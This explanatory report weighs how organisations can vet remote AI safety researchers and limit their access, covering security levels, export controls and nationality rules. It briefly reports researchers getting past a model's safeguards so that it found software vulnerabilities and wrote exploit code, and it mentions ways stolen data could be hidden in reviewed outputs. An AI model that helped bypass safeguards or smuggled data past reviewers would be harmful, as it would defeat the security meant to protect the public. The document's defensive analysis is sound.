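The organisation could work with a remote researcher on public material for six months, then ask the staff member who knew their work best for a written recommendation. Two other people could meet the researcher separately, perhaps one in Nairobi and one at a conference. Somebody who had taken no part in this could then read the file and decide. That would be a sound basis for lending the researcher an account on an unreleased model, because the organisation can log the account's use and close it. It would be a much weaker basis for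 sending them the biological results, because six months of public work would have given them little chance to show that they can keep a secret.

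## Matching access to the level of vetting

An organisation can limit a researcher's access instead of learning more about them. Someone who never receives a secret can't leak it, whether they are an infiltrator, a victim of blackmail or careless with email. Limits on access are therefore more dependable than most checks, which require guessing what a person will do. But these limits usually also reduce what the researcher can discover.

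### Tools for limiting access

The simplest tool is redaction, such as cutting the procedures from the results of a biological test. Before sending the document, the organisation should ask an expert to try to reconstruct the deleted parts, since a short gap is often easy to fill from published work. Redaction also limits the research, because somebody who sees only the scores can check the statistics but not whether the graders marked a dangerous answer as harmless.

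The organisation can let researchers use a model without giving them its weights. RAND's 2024 report on protecting weights notes that most uses don't need free access to the full weights, so a company can put restricted software between the user and the model. A determined user could still train an imitation on the model's answers, which is one reason to cap the number of questions from each login.

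Interpretability researchers need more than a model's answers. They study its internal calculations, so their programs have to run where the weights are. A remote researcher can write and test such a program on a public model, then send it to staff who review it, run it on the secret model and return the results. The staff also have to check the output, because a program can hide stolen data in an innocent-looking chart. Every bug means another round of review, so an experiment that would otherwise take an afternoon could take weeks.

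In a *logged workspace*, the researcher works on the organisation's computers through a remote screen and can't download anything, though they can still photograph the screen. To make leaks easier to trace, the organisation can give each reader a slightly different copy, a method Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call a "canary trap". If a copy leaks, the organisation can use its unique details to identify the person who received it, though someone may have stolen it from them. The differences must not harm the research, and readers can find them by comparing copies.

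An organisation can also divide a secret so that nobody knows all of it. One team might know how it designs its models and another how it prepares the training data, so an infiltrator in either team could steal only half of the secret. But research often consists of combining what the two teams know, and the person best able to do that would also have the most to leak.

*Two-person approval* suits irreversible actions such as copying weights. If each of two people has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of being willing to steal, the chance that both are is one in a million. The real risk of theft would be higher, because one person can recruit the other, or the second may approve requests without reading them. PTI's *Root Zone KSK Operator Personnel Security Policy* (2025) covers the staff who manage the main cryptographic key for the internet's naming system. It warns that two-person rules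 depend on good personnel security. Two-person rules also can't control what people remember after reading a file.

*Provisional access* lets someone start on a small part of the work before the checks are complete. For example, their account might expire after 30 days and allow 200 questions a day. The organisation can extend access if the person behaves well, but good conduct during a trial is weak evidence of how they will behave when the stakes are higher, as is a clean reputation.

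Finally, the researcher can make a *short visit*. They read the material in a supervised room without a phone, and staff check their notes before they leave. They could hardly memorise a 300-page test report, but they might remember a single crucial step, so a visit works best when the danger comes from having the data in bulk.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 report divided attackers into five classes by capability and described the security that would probably stop each one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues applied the same scale to training methods in July 2026. A company can aim for different levels, for instance level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its methods.

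| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | What it means for remote work on secret methods |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | Amateurs | Basic account and device security |
| **2** | Professionals looking for easy targets | Encrypted devices; only teams that need a method hear about it |
| **3** | Criminal syndicates, disgruntled staff | No personal devices; formal groups of people for each secret; background screening for relevant roles |
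| **4** | Most operations by leading state hackers | Work only from a few approved offices; two people needed to open the most sensitive material |
| **5** | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | No remote work |

Each level includes the measures from the levels below it. Level 3 adds background screening of new staff and many limits on what they can access. Level 4 has stricter limits, partly because Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think a state may succeed in planting an employee. Strong barriers between projects would then confine that employee to one area. At level 5, some staff may have to live on site.

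The levels summarise expert judgement, and nobody has tested whether a company at level 3 stops the attackers listed there. RAND interviewed 32 experts for the 2024 report. They largely agreed about levels 1 and 2. However, some thought level 3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to weights. Some wanted to cut the number to the low tens, but others thought this was unnecessary or unworkable. As a partial solution, RAND suggests tightening the software people use to access the weights, so that more people can work with a model without being able to copy it.

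The right level depends on what an organisation is protecting and from whom, and RAND leaves that choice to the organisation. Levels 1 and 2 cost little. At level 4, a researcher working from a flat in Nairobi can't use the protected methods, however well they did in vetting.

### The SL5 Standard

RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet reach level 5. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, wants leading AI companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach it within six months of deciding to. The group published the first draft of its standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), in March 2026 and updated it in June (SL5 Task Force, 2026). Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, though that doesn't commit either company to following it. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level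 5 Taskforce*, even the best current practice at AI companies falls short of level 5.

The draft is mainly for a company close to automating its own AI research. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, up to $1 billion and several years to spend. Thiergart and colleagues start their defense with a network that has no connection to the outside world. The weights sit in an inner section of this network, in a single building, and hardware limits how fast data can leave that section.

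If the weights fill 2 terabytes and the speed limit is 100 kilobytes a second, copying them out would take about 231 days, while copying a 20-kilobyte description of a training method would take a fifth of a second. The limit therefore protects weights well but does little to protect methods. Even for weights, RAND's experts disagreed about whether such limits work and how much they would obstruct legitimate research.

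Staff can reach the protected network only from "Red Zones", rooms built to rules adapted from those for protecting American intelligence secrets. The walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken shell with shielding against radio signals. The rooms have no windows unless safety codes require them, and people enter through two interlocking doors. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones are banned, which also rules out video calls. Two authorised people must be present at all times.

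Working from home is therefore impossible in practice. An office in another city can qualify if it meets the same requirements and has an encrypted link to the main site. In principle that office could be in Nairobi, but a company is very unlikely to build one for a single researcher, and the researcher couldn't work there alone.

The company gives every position and every outside developer a sensitivity level, from SenL-1 to SenL-5, based on what the holder or developer can access. A junior engineer who handles model weights may therefore need deeper checks than a senior manager who doesn't.

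| Tier | Checks and monitoring | What the person agrees to |
|---|---|---|
| **SenL-1**, ordinary company access, and **SenL-2** | A detailed background form; periodic criminal checks and account audits | A standard confidentiality agreement and monitoring |
| **SenL-3** | The same form, with closer monitoring | Also to report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs |
| **SenL-4** | Also interviews with the person and with referees | Also to give notice of travel and accept two-person approval |
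| **SenL-5**, custodians of weights | As for SenL-4, with the most intensive monitoring | Also to follow special rules for custodians, and restrictions after leaving |

Only people at SenL-5 may enter a Red Zone without an escort. Everyone else, including those at SenL-4, must have a SenL-5 colleague with them throughout, and the company logs what they do. A visiting researcher could therefore enter without passing the deepest checks, but this would take up the escort's time.

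The company repeats the checks every 18 months at SenL-1 and more often at each higher tier, up to every 13 months at SenL-5. That is a difference of only five months, so the tiers differ much more in how deep the checks go than in how often they happen. By comparison, formal reviews of a British security check are ten years apart. The company also repeats the checks when someone moves to a higher tier or when monitoring raises a concern.

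The background form is modeled on the SF-86, the form used for American security clearances. A company can ask the same questions, but it has far fewer ways to check the answers because it can't search intelligence files. Lying on a company's version also generally isn't a federal crime, as it is on the SF-86.

Thiergart and colleagues call private vetting "inherently limited" and list as an open question whether it can be enough at this level or whether the government has to take part. This is a serious gap because the scheme depends on the few people at SenL-5 who can enter the rooms unescorted. Two-person approval is partly a response to it, but PTI's warning also applies here, since weak vetting makes it more likely that both people are untrustworthy.

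The SL5 Task Force has since described two routes in *Personnel Screening*. It considers a partnership with government investigators the strongest form of assurance, although this may need new legal authority. The other route is the SenL tiers, which a company can adopt by itself. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who worked on both RAND reports, also wants American agencies to design screening for AI staff, possibly with exceptions to employment law, and cites the US nuclear regulator as a precedent.

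Government vetting would add information a company can't get, but it wouldn't remove the doubt. About two-thirds of the American spies in Herbig's database held a clearance when they began spying. That is a good reason to put more effort into securing the rooms and the network. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted seem to have had similar priorities, since their ten most important tasks in AI security included two kinds of hardware protection but not personnel vetting.

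Thiergart and colleagues also leave open how to screen non-US citizens to an equivalent standard, and how much monitoring is feasible under the privacy laws of California and Illinois.

### Secrecy rules at small research groups

Even a group of ten people, too small to build shielded rooms, can control who has access to its information. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, took a drastic approach in November 2018, when its director, Nate Soares, announced that most new results would be "nondisclosed by default". They would stay inside the institute unless someone specifically decided to release them. MIRI worried that some results could speed up dangerous AI. It also wanted researchers to think without stopping to ask whether each idea would be safe to publish.

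A rule that keeps all results private until someone reviews them is easy to apply and understand, but it treats harmless and dangerous results alike until that review. Outsiders can't find mistakes in unpublished work, and the researchers have less to show a future employer. MIRI reported in late 2020 that its private research had largely failed to produce the results it hoped for. Outsiders can't tell whether more criticism would have helped, because they never saw most of the research. By 2024 MIRI had made policy and public communication its priority, which need much less secrecy.

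Conjecture, a London AI company, published a more selective policy in July 2022 that sorted projects into three kinds. Anyone could hear about a public project, a fixed group such as the company's staff could hear about a private one, and only named people could hear about a secret one. Each restricted project had a list of the people who knew about it, so the company would know whom to ask if something leaked. Such a list can't show whether those people should have access, so it works best in a group whose members already know each other well.

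More recent policies divide information more finely. METR, which holds several companies' secrets, uses six levels and animal codenames. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a similar progression for larger companies. At level 2, teams informally share sensitive research only with people who need it. At level 3, the company names each group, gives it a codeword and a separate confidentiality agreement, and uses software to keep everyone else out.

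For a small group with remote collaborators, the best first step is probably to list who may read each sensitive document. This takes little effort, and it makes someone decide, for example, whether a person who comments on drafts from another country needs to see the appendix. The group also has to set permissions to match the list, because people who aren't on it can still get into a folder that is open to anyone with the link.

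### The Nairobi researcher's three requests

Suppose that full vetting of the Nairobi researcher costs £5,000 and cuts the chance that they misuse the material they asked for from 0.2% to 0.1%. Its value is then

*saving = reduction in the chance of misuse × harm if it happens*

| Request | Possible harm | Expected loss without vetting | Saved by vetting | Expected loss after vetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
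| **(a)** Redacted transcripts | £100,000 | £200 | £100 | £100 |
| **(b)** Unreleased model | £20 million | £40,000 | £20,000 | £20,000 |
| **(c)** Biological results | £1 billion | £2 million | £1 million | £1 million |

These figures are all invented. If they were right, vetting would pay for itself when the possible harm is above £5 million, so it would waste money on the transcripts but be good value for the other two requests.

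However, restricting access may reduce the loss more cheaply than vetting. Suppose the organisation spends £3,000 on a logged account for request (b), caps the number of questions and blocks those about cyberattacks and biology. If this cuts the possible harm from £20 million to £2 million, the expected loss falls from £40,000 to £4,000 without any vetting. That saves £36,000, nearly twice as much as vetting would. Full vetting would then save only another £2,000, which is less than its £5,000 cost.

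In (c), vetting saves 200 times what it costs but still leaves an expected loss of £1 million. Unless the researcher's work on the file is worth more than that, the organisation should refuse access even if the vetting finds nothing wrong.

### Where the sums mislead

The probabilities are the least reliable numbers because nobody has measured them for AI researchers. If both were ten times lower, vetting would save £2,000 on request (b), and the organisation should skip it even without the limits on the account. The answer for (a) would hold unless the probabilities were at least 50 times higher, so the organisation can rely on it much more than on the answer for (b).

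The table also uses the same assumed chance of misuse for all three requests. Redacted transcripts are unlikely to interest a foreign intelligence service, but an unreleased model or a recipe for a weapon might. The most dangerous material is likely to attract the people best prepared to pass a check, so vetting may be least effective for the requests where the table shows the largest benefit from it.

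The value of vetting also depends on whose losses are counted. Nevo points out that AI companies bear only a fraction of the harm if someone compromises their systems. If the biological results led to £1 billion of harm but cost the organisation only £2 million, vetting would save it £2,000, and a manager who looked only at the accounts would decide against vetting.

Averages are also a poor guide to rare disasters. An expected loss of £1 million from a rare disaster means that almost certainly nothing happens, but very occasionally many people die. A company can't make up for those deaths with the profits from its other projects. Small risks also add up, as they did with Mythos. If the organisation admits 50 researchers, each with a 0.1% chance of misusing the file, the chance that at least one does is about 5%.

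The calculations also leave out honest researchers. A check can wrongly reject them, and months of waiting may lead them to take other work. If their project would have made the model safer, the calculations should include that lost benefit, though it is even harder to estimate than the harm from a leak.

### What the organisation could offer

Because its estimates are so uncertain, the organisation should prefer arrangements that would still make sense if the estimates were several times too high or too low.

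The organisation can send the redacted transcripts after a video call and a quick test that the researcher controls the forum account. It should have someone else check the redaction first, because that does more than vetting to limit the harm. Useful comments on the transcripts would be a reason to offer the researcher more work.

For the unreleased model, the organisation should confirm the researcher's legal identity and sign a contract, even if it skips the rest of the £5,000 vetting. It could then open a logged account for 30 days, with usage capped at what the project needs. If the researcher later needs to ask the model about cyberattacks or remove the cap, the possible harm rises again and the organisation should reconsider full vetting. It should also agree in advance how to distinguish an unusual experiment from someone using a stolen password, so that an honest researcher doesn't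 lose access because of heavy use one night.

The organisation should refuse to send the biological results, and explain that the refusal reflects the danger of the file and isn't a judgement on the researcher's five years of good posts. The researcher may still be able to do much of the work. They could write a program that compares the graders' scores, test it on invented data and send it to staff, who would run it on the real file and return totals without any of the model's answers. If the project needs an expert to read the answers, the organisation should look for a biologist who already has permission to see them and have the Nairobi researcher help design the questions.

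## Who is excluded by residency, nationality and cost

So far, the Nairobi researcher's chances have depended on how dangerous each file is and how well the organisation can limit its use. But often a rule about passports, years of residence or work permits ends the application before anyone considers either question. Sometimes the checks cost more than the project can afford.

### Years in Britain, citizenship in America

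UK AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical posts, and it sponsors their visas. For other posts, applicants must meet the civil service's nationality rules, for instance by holding Commonwealth citizenship or settled status. Kenya belongs to the Commonwealth, so the Nairobi researcher would meet these rules too. A Brazilian would probably first need the right to live in Britain permanently.

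The residence conditions for vetting are harder to meet. The table shows when a researcher who moved to Britain in January 2027 would usually become eligible.

| Post or check at AISI | Usual residence in Britain | Eligible from |
|---|---|---|
| Technical post without national security vetting | No minimum given | Arrival |
| Counter-terrorist check or security check | 2 years or more | January 2029 |
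| The security engineer post advertised in July 2026, which needs a security check | 5 years | January 2032 |
| Developed vetting | 10 years or more | January 2037 |

AISI doesn't explain why the engineer needs five years' residence for a check that usually requires two. It may want a longer history for someone who builds its defences, or a recruiter may have copied older wording. Both periods are qualified by "usually" or "normally", so an applicant with three years' residence has reason to ask before giving up. AISI is more guarded about nationality in its call for expressions of interest, where it says it "may be able" to offer roles to people of any nationality. Because it strongly prefers people eligible for a counter-terrorist check, a new arrival could be at a disadvantage for two years even in a post that doesn't require the check.

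Residence matters because vetting officers rely heavily on British records, which contain very little about someone who arrived in the UK last month. A British citizen returning from ten years in Nairobi could therefore be harder to vet than a Kenyan who has lived in Leeds since 2016. Residence is a more defensible criterion than place of birth because it reflects how much of a person's past the officers can check.

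US agencies normally grant clearances only to citizens, however long a foreigner has lived in the country. They occasionally give a foreigner with rare skills a limited authorisation, but it doesn't extend to Top Secret. Even after fifteen years in Maryland, the Nairobi researcher would have to become a citizen before taking a post at the American institute that requires a Top Secret clearance.

Taking either institute's job would also mean leaving Nairobi. AISI staff can work from London or from government offices in six other British cities, but only occasionally from abroad.

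### Fellowships and grants

Research fellowships usually involve lighter checks, but many restrict where fellows can live. In 2025, Anthropic's fellows programme required work authorisation in the United States, Britain or Canada, and the company didn't sponsor visas. Fellows could work remotely, but they had to be in the country where they were authorised to work during the programme. MATS, a research training programme, ran its main cohorts in person in Berkeley and London, so participants from abroad needed permission to enter the United States or Britain.

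Online programmes are much easier to join. SPAR and AI Safety Camp, which match people with part-time research projects, have long taken participants from many countries. The Long-Term Future Fund has given grants to individuals who work where they live. A grantee in Nairobi doesn't need an American work permit to do research at home, although sanctions and banking rules can still block payment.

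Some of these exclusions probably stem from law rather than security. Anthropic expected most of its 2025 fellows to use openly available models and the same paid service as its customers, so secrecy probably wasn't the reason for its location rule. Employment, tax and immigration law seem likelier reasons. Better vetting would not help a researcher whom an organisation cannot legally employ.

A grant funds a researcher but doesn't give them access to unreleased models. Someone in Nairobi can build a career studying public models, but working with an unreleased one may still require a visa or a company willing to make an exception.

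### A fixed cost on a short project

Vetting costs about the same for a short project as for a long one. At the £5,000 assumed earlier, it would add about 1% to the cost of paying an employee £150,000 a year for three years. It would add a third to the cost of a fellow with a three-month stipend of £15,000, reducing the number of fellows a £60,000 budget could support from four to three.

Delay also excludes some applicants. An American Secret-level clearance can take about as long as the fellowship. Someone with savings or a secure job can wait for a result, but a researcher whose grant runs out in the meantime may have to take other work. Applicants may also pay for police certificates, translations and travel to an in-person passport check before they earn anything.

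No one knows how many people drop out this way. Agencies publish processing times, but these start only when an agency begins collecting the applicant's information, so they exclude the months spent looking for a sponsor. No institute or AI company seems to publish how many offers lapsed while a candidate waited, or how many good researchers saw the residence condition and never applied. There are only anecdotes, and people with bad experiences are more likely to tell them.

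### Export law inside the office

American export law can apply even when nothing leaves the country. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, this counts as an export to that person's country, called a *deemed export*. A foreign person is broadly anyone who is not a US citizen, a permanent resident (green card holder), or a protected refugee or asylee, so the term includes an engineer on a work visa. Sending the same technology to Nairobi is an ordinary export to Kenya.

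Most AI work doesn't involve controlled technology, but Just Security argues that a model's answers can qualify. It argues that the danger is greatest when a tester tries to get weapons or hacking information from an unreleased model. The tester can't know beforehand what the model will produce.

Chip makers and defence contractors have dealt with deemed exports for decades through *technology control plans*, written procedures for who may see what. The Commerce Department looks for six elements in a plan: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. AI companies would need to change the usual records of who opened which file, since these won't show what a model generated on request. Just Security recommends logging what staff ask and what the model answers.

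The proposal would have the company check most staff only for immigration status and against sanctions lists. The company would also review the foreign contacts of people who query unreleased models or run biological and cyber tests. The few who could move model weights or disable safeguards would undergo something closer to a security clearance investigation.

Some foreign staff would still need a licence. The company has to apply for each person separately and include a résumé, which officials use to assess the risk that the technology will end up somewhere else. Until they decide, the company must keep that person away from the controlled work.

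Chinese nationals face the strictest limits. Licence exceptions let companies release some technology to nationals of partner countries, but no comparable exception covers China. The separate rules on arms exports go further, because officials have a policy of refusing licences for Chinese nationals. A company can't always predict which set of rules a model's answer will fall under, so according to Just Security it is likely to exclude some staff from work designed to elicit weapons information. A Chinese engineer might therefore be barred from testing whether a model is dangerous, even if allowed to help make it more capable.

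### Eighteen days in June 2026

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for general use, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, was for a small number of organisations doing defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon then found a way past some of Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. The government learned of their report.

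On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to any foreign person in the world, including foreign persons among its own employees in the United States, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Fortune (2026) described the order as covering all non-citizen employees, which would be a wider group because export law doesn't count green-card holders as foreign persons.

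Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to verify its users' nationality in real time. It therefore switched off both models for every customer, including Americans, and its foreign staff lost access too. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and argued that a narrow flaw shouldn't justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users.

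Commerce often sends companies private "is-informed" letters telling them that a particular export needs a licence. These usually concern specific buyers, such as firms in the Chinese chip industry. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this order unprecedented.

Mayer Brown also notes that Commerce treated using a model over the internet as exporting it, a departure that matters more to remote researchers. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had said that people can use software remotely without this being an export, provided they don't receive the technology or source code. If remote use now counts as an export, the Nairobi researcher's account on an unreleased American model could need a licence even though the weights never leave California. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada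 sued, arguing among other things that the government had exceeded its authority.

On 26 June, Commerce exempted the foreign staff of Anthropic and of "certain trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The exemption didn't mention Fable 5. On paper, for the next four days, a foreign engineer at Anthropic could use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, but not Fable 5, which was built for the public.

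Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. The letter, quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), also explicitly ended the licence requirement for deemed exports.

Anthropic says that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could write the same exploit. The company has an obvious interest in that conclusion. It still trained a new filter, which blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless coding requests. It describes changes to its safeguards and its cooperation with the government, but no new checks on foreign staff. An American criminal could have used the bypass as easily as a foreign one, so a nationality rule was a strange remedy. In the government's defence, Mayer Brown accepts that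 the worry about foreign military intelligence had a factual basis, and export law was a tool officials already had.

### What has happened since

The June settlement covered only those two models. Just Security cites reporting that officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees of American AI companies from the most advanced models, but left the ban out of an executive order because the industry objected. The settlement does not prevent officials from considering such a ban again.

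In July, CNBC reported that companies would need explicit government approval for the lists of partners allowed to use restricted models. A White House official denied that the government approves releases and called participation voluntary, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI models*. Both accounts may be true, since a company might treat a voluntary request as an instruction after the events of June.

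Fortune (2026) reported that the White House agreed on a voluntary framework with leading developers in August but doesn't plan to publish it or the list of "trusted partners". Outside evaluators therefore can't plan for the framework's conditions. Under the framework, the government would review a model for 30 days before release. During that time, companies would limit employees' access to the model and keep it in a high-security environment with detailed logs, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The access limit seems to apply to Americans too, but it would probably be hardest on researchers who work from home, and it would apply during the month when outside testing is most useful.

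According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the licence requirement for data centres in Commerce's 19 November rule on remote access to advanced chips depends on whether they provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China or certain other countries. A Chinese citizen employed by a London charity wouldn't trigger the requirement by using the charity's rented chips.

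### Why governments draw lines by country

The better argument for nationality rules is that an employer may be unable to check the years a researcher spent abroad, and that a foreign state can threaten relatives who still live there. This argument doesn't assume that foreigners are dishonest, since a researcher who detests that government may be the most exposed to its threats.

Two Republican senators, Tom Cotton and Mike Lee, made a version of this argument in June about US national laboratories. They cited China's National Intelligence Law, which requires citizens to assist state intelligence work. IANS's *Senate Republicans Push to Restrict Chinese Access to US National Labs* (2026) reports more than 5,000 visits by Chinese nationals in the 2025 financial year. The senators called this a "systemic exposure" and have introduced a bill to restrict access. But the number of visits doesn't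 show what the visitors saw, and some may have come only for a conference.

A nationality rule also has advantages. It is cheap to administer and predictable, and managers can't waive it for a charming candidate, which matters because people are poor at judging honesty in person.

The arithmetic is much less favourable to rejecting every foreigner. In the earlier example, two of 1,000 applicants are hostile. Suppose that 700 of the 1,000 are foreign and that foreigners are six times as likely to be hostile, roughly the ratio the Cato Institute found for identified spies in the whole American population. On average, 1.87 of the two hostile applicants would then be foreign. Rejecting every foreigner would remove nearly all the danger, but it would also exclude 698 honest researchers, or about 370 for each hostile one. The imaginary background check wrongly flagged 50 honest people for each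 hostile one it caught, and the organisation could investigate those 50 before rejecting anyone.

Even that calculation makes the rule look more effective than it is, because a foreign intelligence service that can't place its own nationals can recruit citizens, as Cuba did with Ana Montes.

Single cases can also make nationality look more informative than it is. After the arrest of the OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recorder, Attorney General Todd Blanche described an "alleged attempt by a Saudi national" to steal sensitive communications (Tucker, 2026, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*). Even a conviction would be almost no evidence that other Saudi applicants are a security risk.

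### How many researchers the rules could affect

In July 2023, about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated, according to research cited by Just Security. Fewer are subject to deemed-export rules, because many have since become citizens or permanent residents. Just Security also cites a finding that 38% of authors at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading AI conferences took their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier. These figures cover AI research as a whole. Nobody seems to have published comparable figures for AI safety, or the share of safety researchers who live outside hubs such as London and the San Francisco Bay Area.

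Just Security warns that excluded researchers will join foreign competitors, above all in China. So far, China has struggled to attract people from abroad. For every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, only one person had moved the other way, according to The New York Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). The larger risk for American companies may be that Chinese students stop coming or go home after they graduate.

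These barriers probably won't affect all researchers equally. CNA's *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026) reports a Singapore-based analyst's view that elite researchers and founders may still have the contacts and money to move between countries, while students and mid-career engineers find it harder. A famous professor can get a lawyer, a sponsor and an exception, but someone known only for five years of good forum posts is unlikely to.

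### Ways to exclude fewer people

*Screening by contacts and conduct* would replace the question of where a person is from with a closer review of their foreign ties. A nationality rule rejects a Chinese citizen who left China at twelve and has no family there, but passes an American who runs a business in Shanghai. A review of contacts would probably do the reverse. But if reviewers count every call to a relative as a warning, they will in effect recreate the nationality rule. They should ask who could use the tie and what for, and let the researcher answer.

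The company would also have to screen everyone with the same access. American law forbids many kinds of discrimination by citizenship or national origin, and employers sometimes go further than export rules require. In 2023, General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 after the Justice Department found that it had demanded unnecessary documents from permanent residents, citing export compliance.

Accepting another government's clearance, as American arms-export rules sometimes do, would spare a British or Australian evaluator a second investigation. It would do little for the Nairobi researcher, who has no government sponsor, and an American company wouldn't know how much weight to give any clearance they held. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a joint AI project between the United States and its allies at heavily secured facilities.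 Such a project might admit more nationalities but could still exclude researchers from countries outside the alliance.

*Regional secure sites* would let people handle sensitive material without emigrating. Several organisations could share a supervised room in Nairobi with controlled computers and no phones. If it cost £500,000 a year, the cost per person would be £10,000 with 50 regular users but £100,000 with five, which is more than flying all five to London several times would cost. A secure room also doesn't solve the legal problem, because sending controlled technology to Kenya is an export even if the technology stays in that room.

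*Shared vetting services* deal with cost most directly. Suppose five organisations are considering the same researcher, and each check costs £5,000, catches half of hostile applicants and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones.

| | Five independent checks | One shared check |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | £25,000 | £5,000 |
| Honest researcher flagged at least once | 23% | 5% |
| Honest researcher shut out of all five | About 1 in 3 million | 5% |
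| Hostile applicant admitted by at least one | 97% | 50% |
| Hostile applicant admitted by all five | 3% | 50% |

The shared check is cheaper and gives an infiltrator fewer chances to get in. But a single mistake could end an honest researcher's career in the field or give an infiltrator access to everything. Real screening firms often search the same databases, so shared and separate checks would differ less in practice. A shared service would still need a proper appeal process, and it should report what it found so that each organisation makes its own decision. It would also hold passports and family details for much of a small field, which makes it an attractive target for the people it is meant to stop.

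*More work without secrets* reaches the most people for the least money. Funders can pay for research on public models, and companies can rework confidential questions so that outsiders can study them with invented data. However, some dangerous behaviour may appear only in the newest models, and researchers limited to public projects never get the chance to show that they can handle confidential work. Companies could help by releasing material once it is no longer dangerous. If a company published its test transcripts after fixing the flaws they exposed, the Nairobi researcher could study real evidence six months late, without a visa, a licence or a background check.
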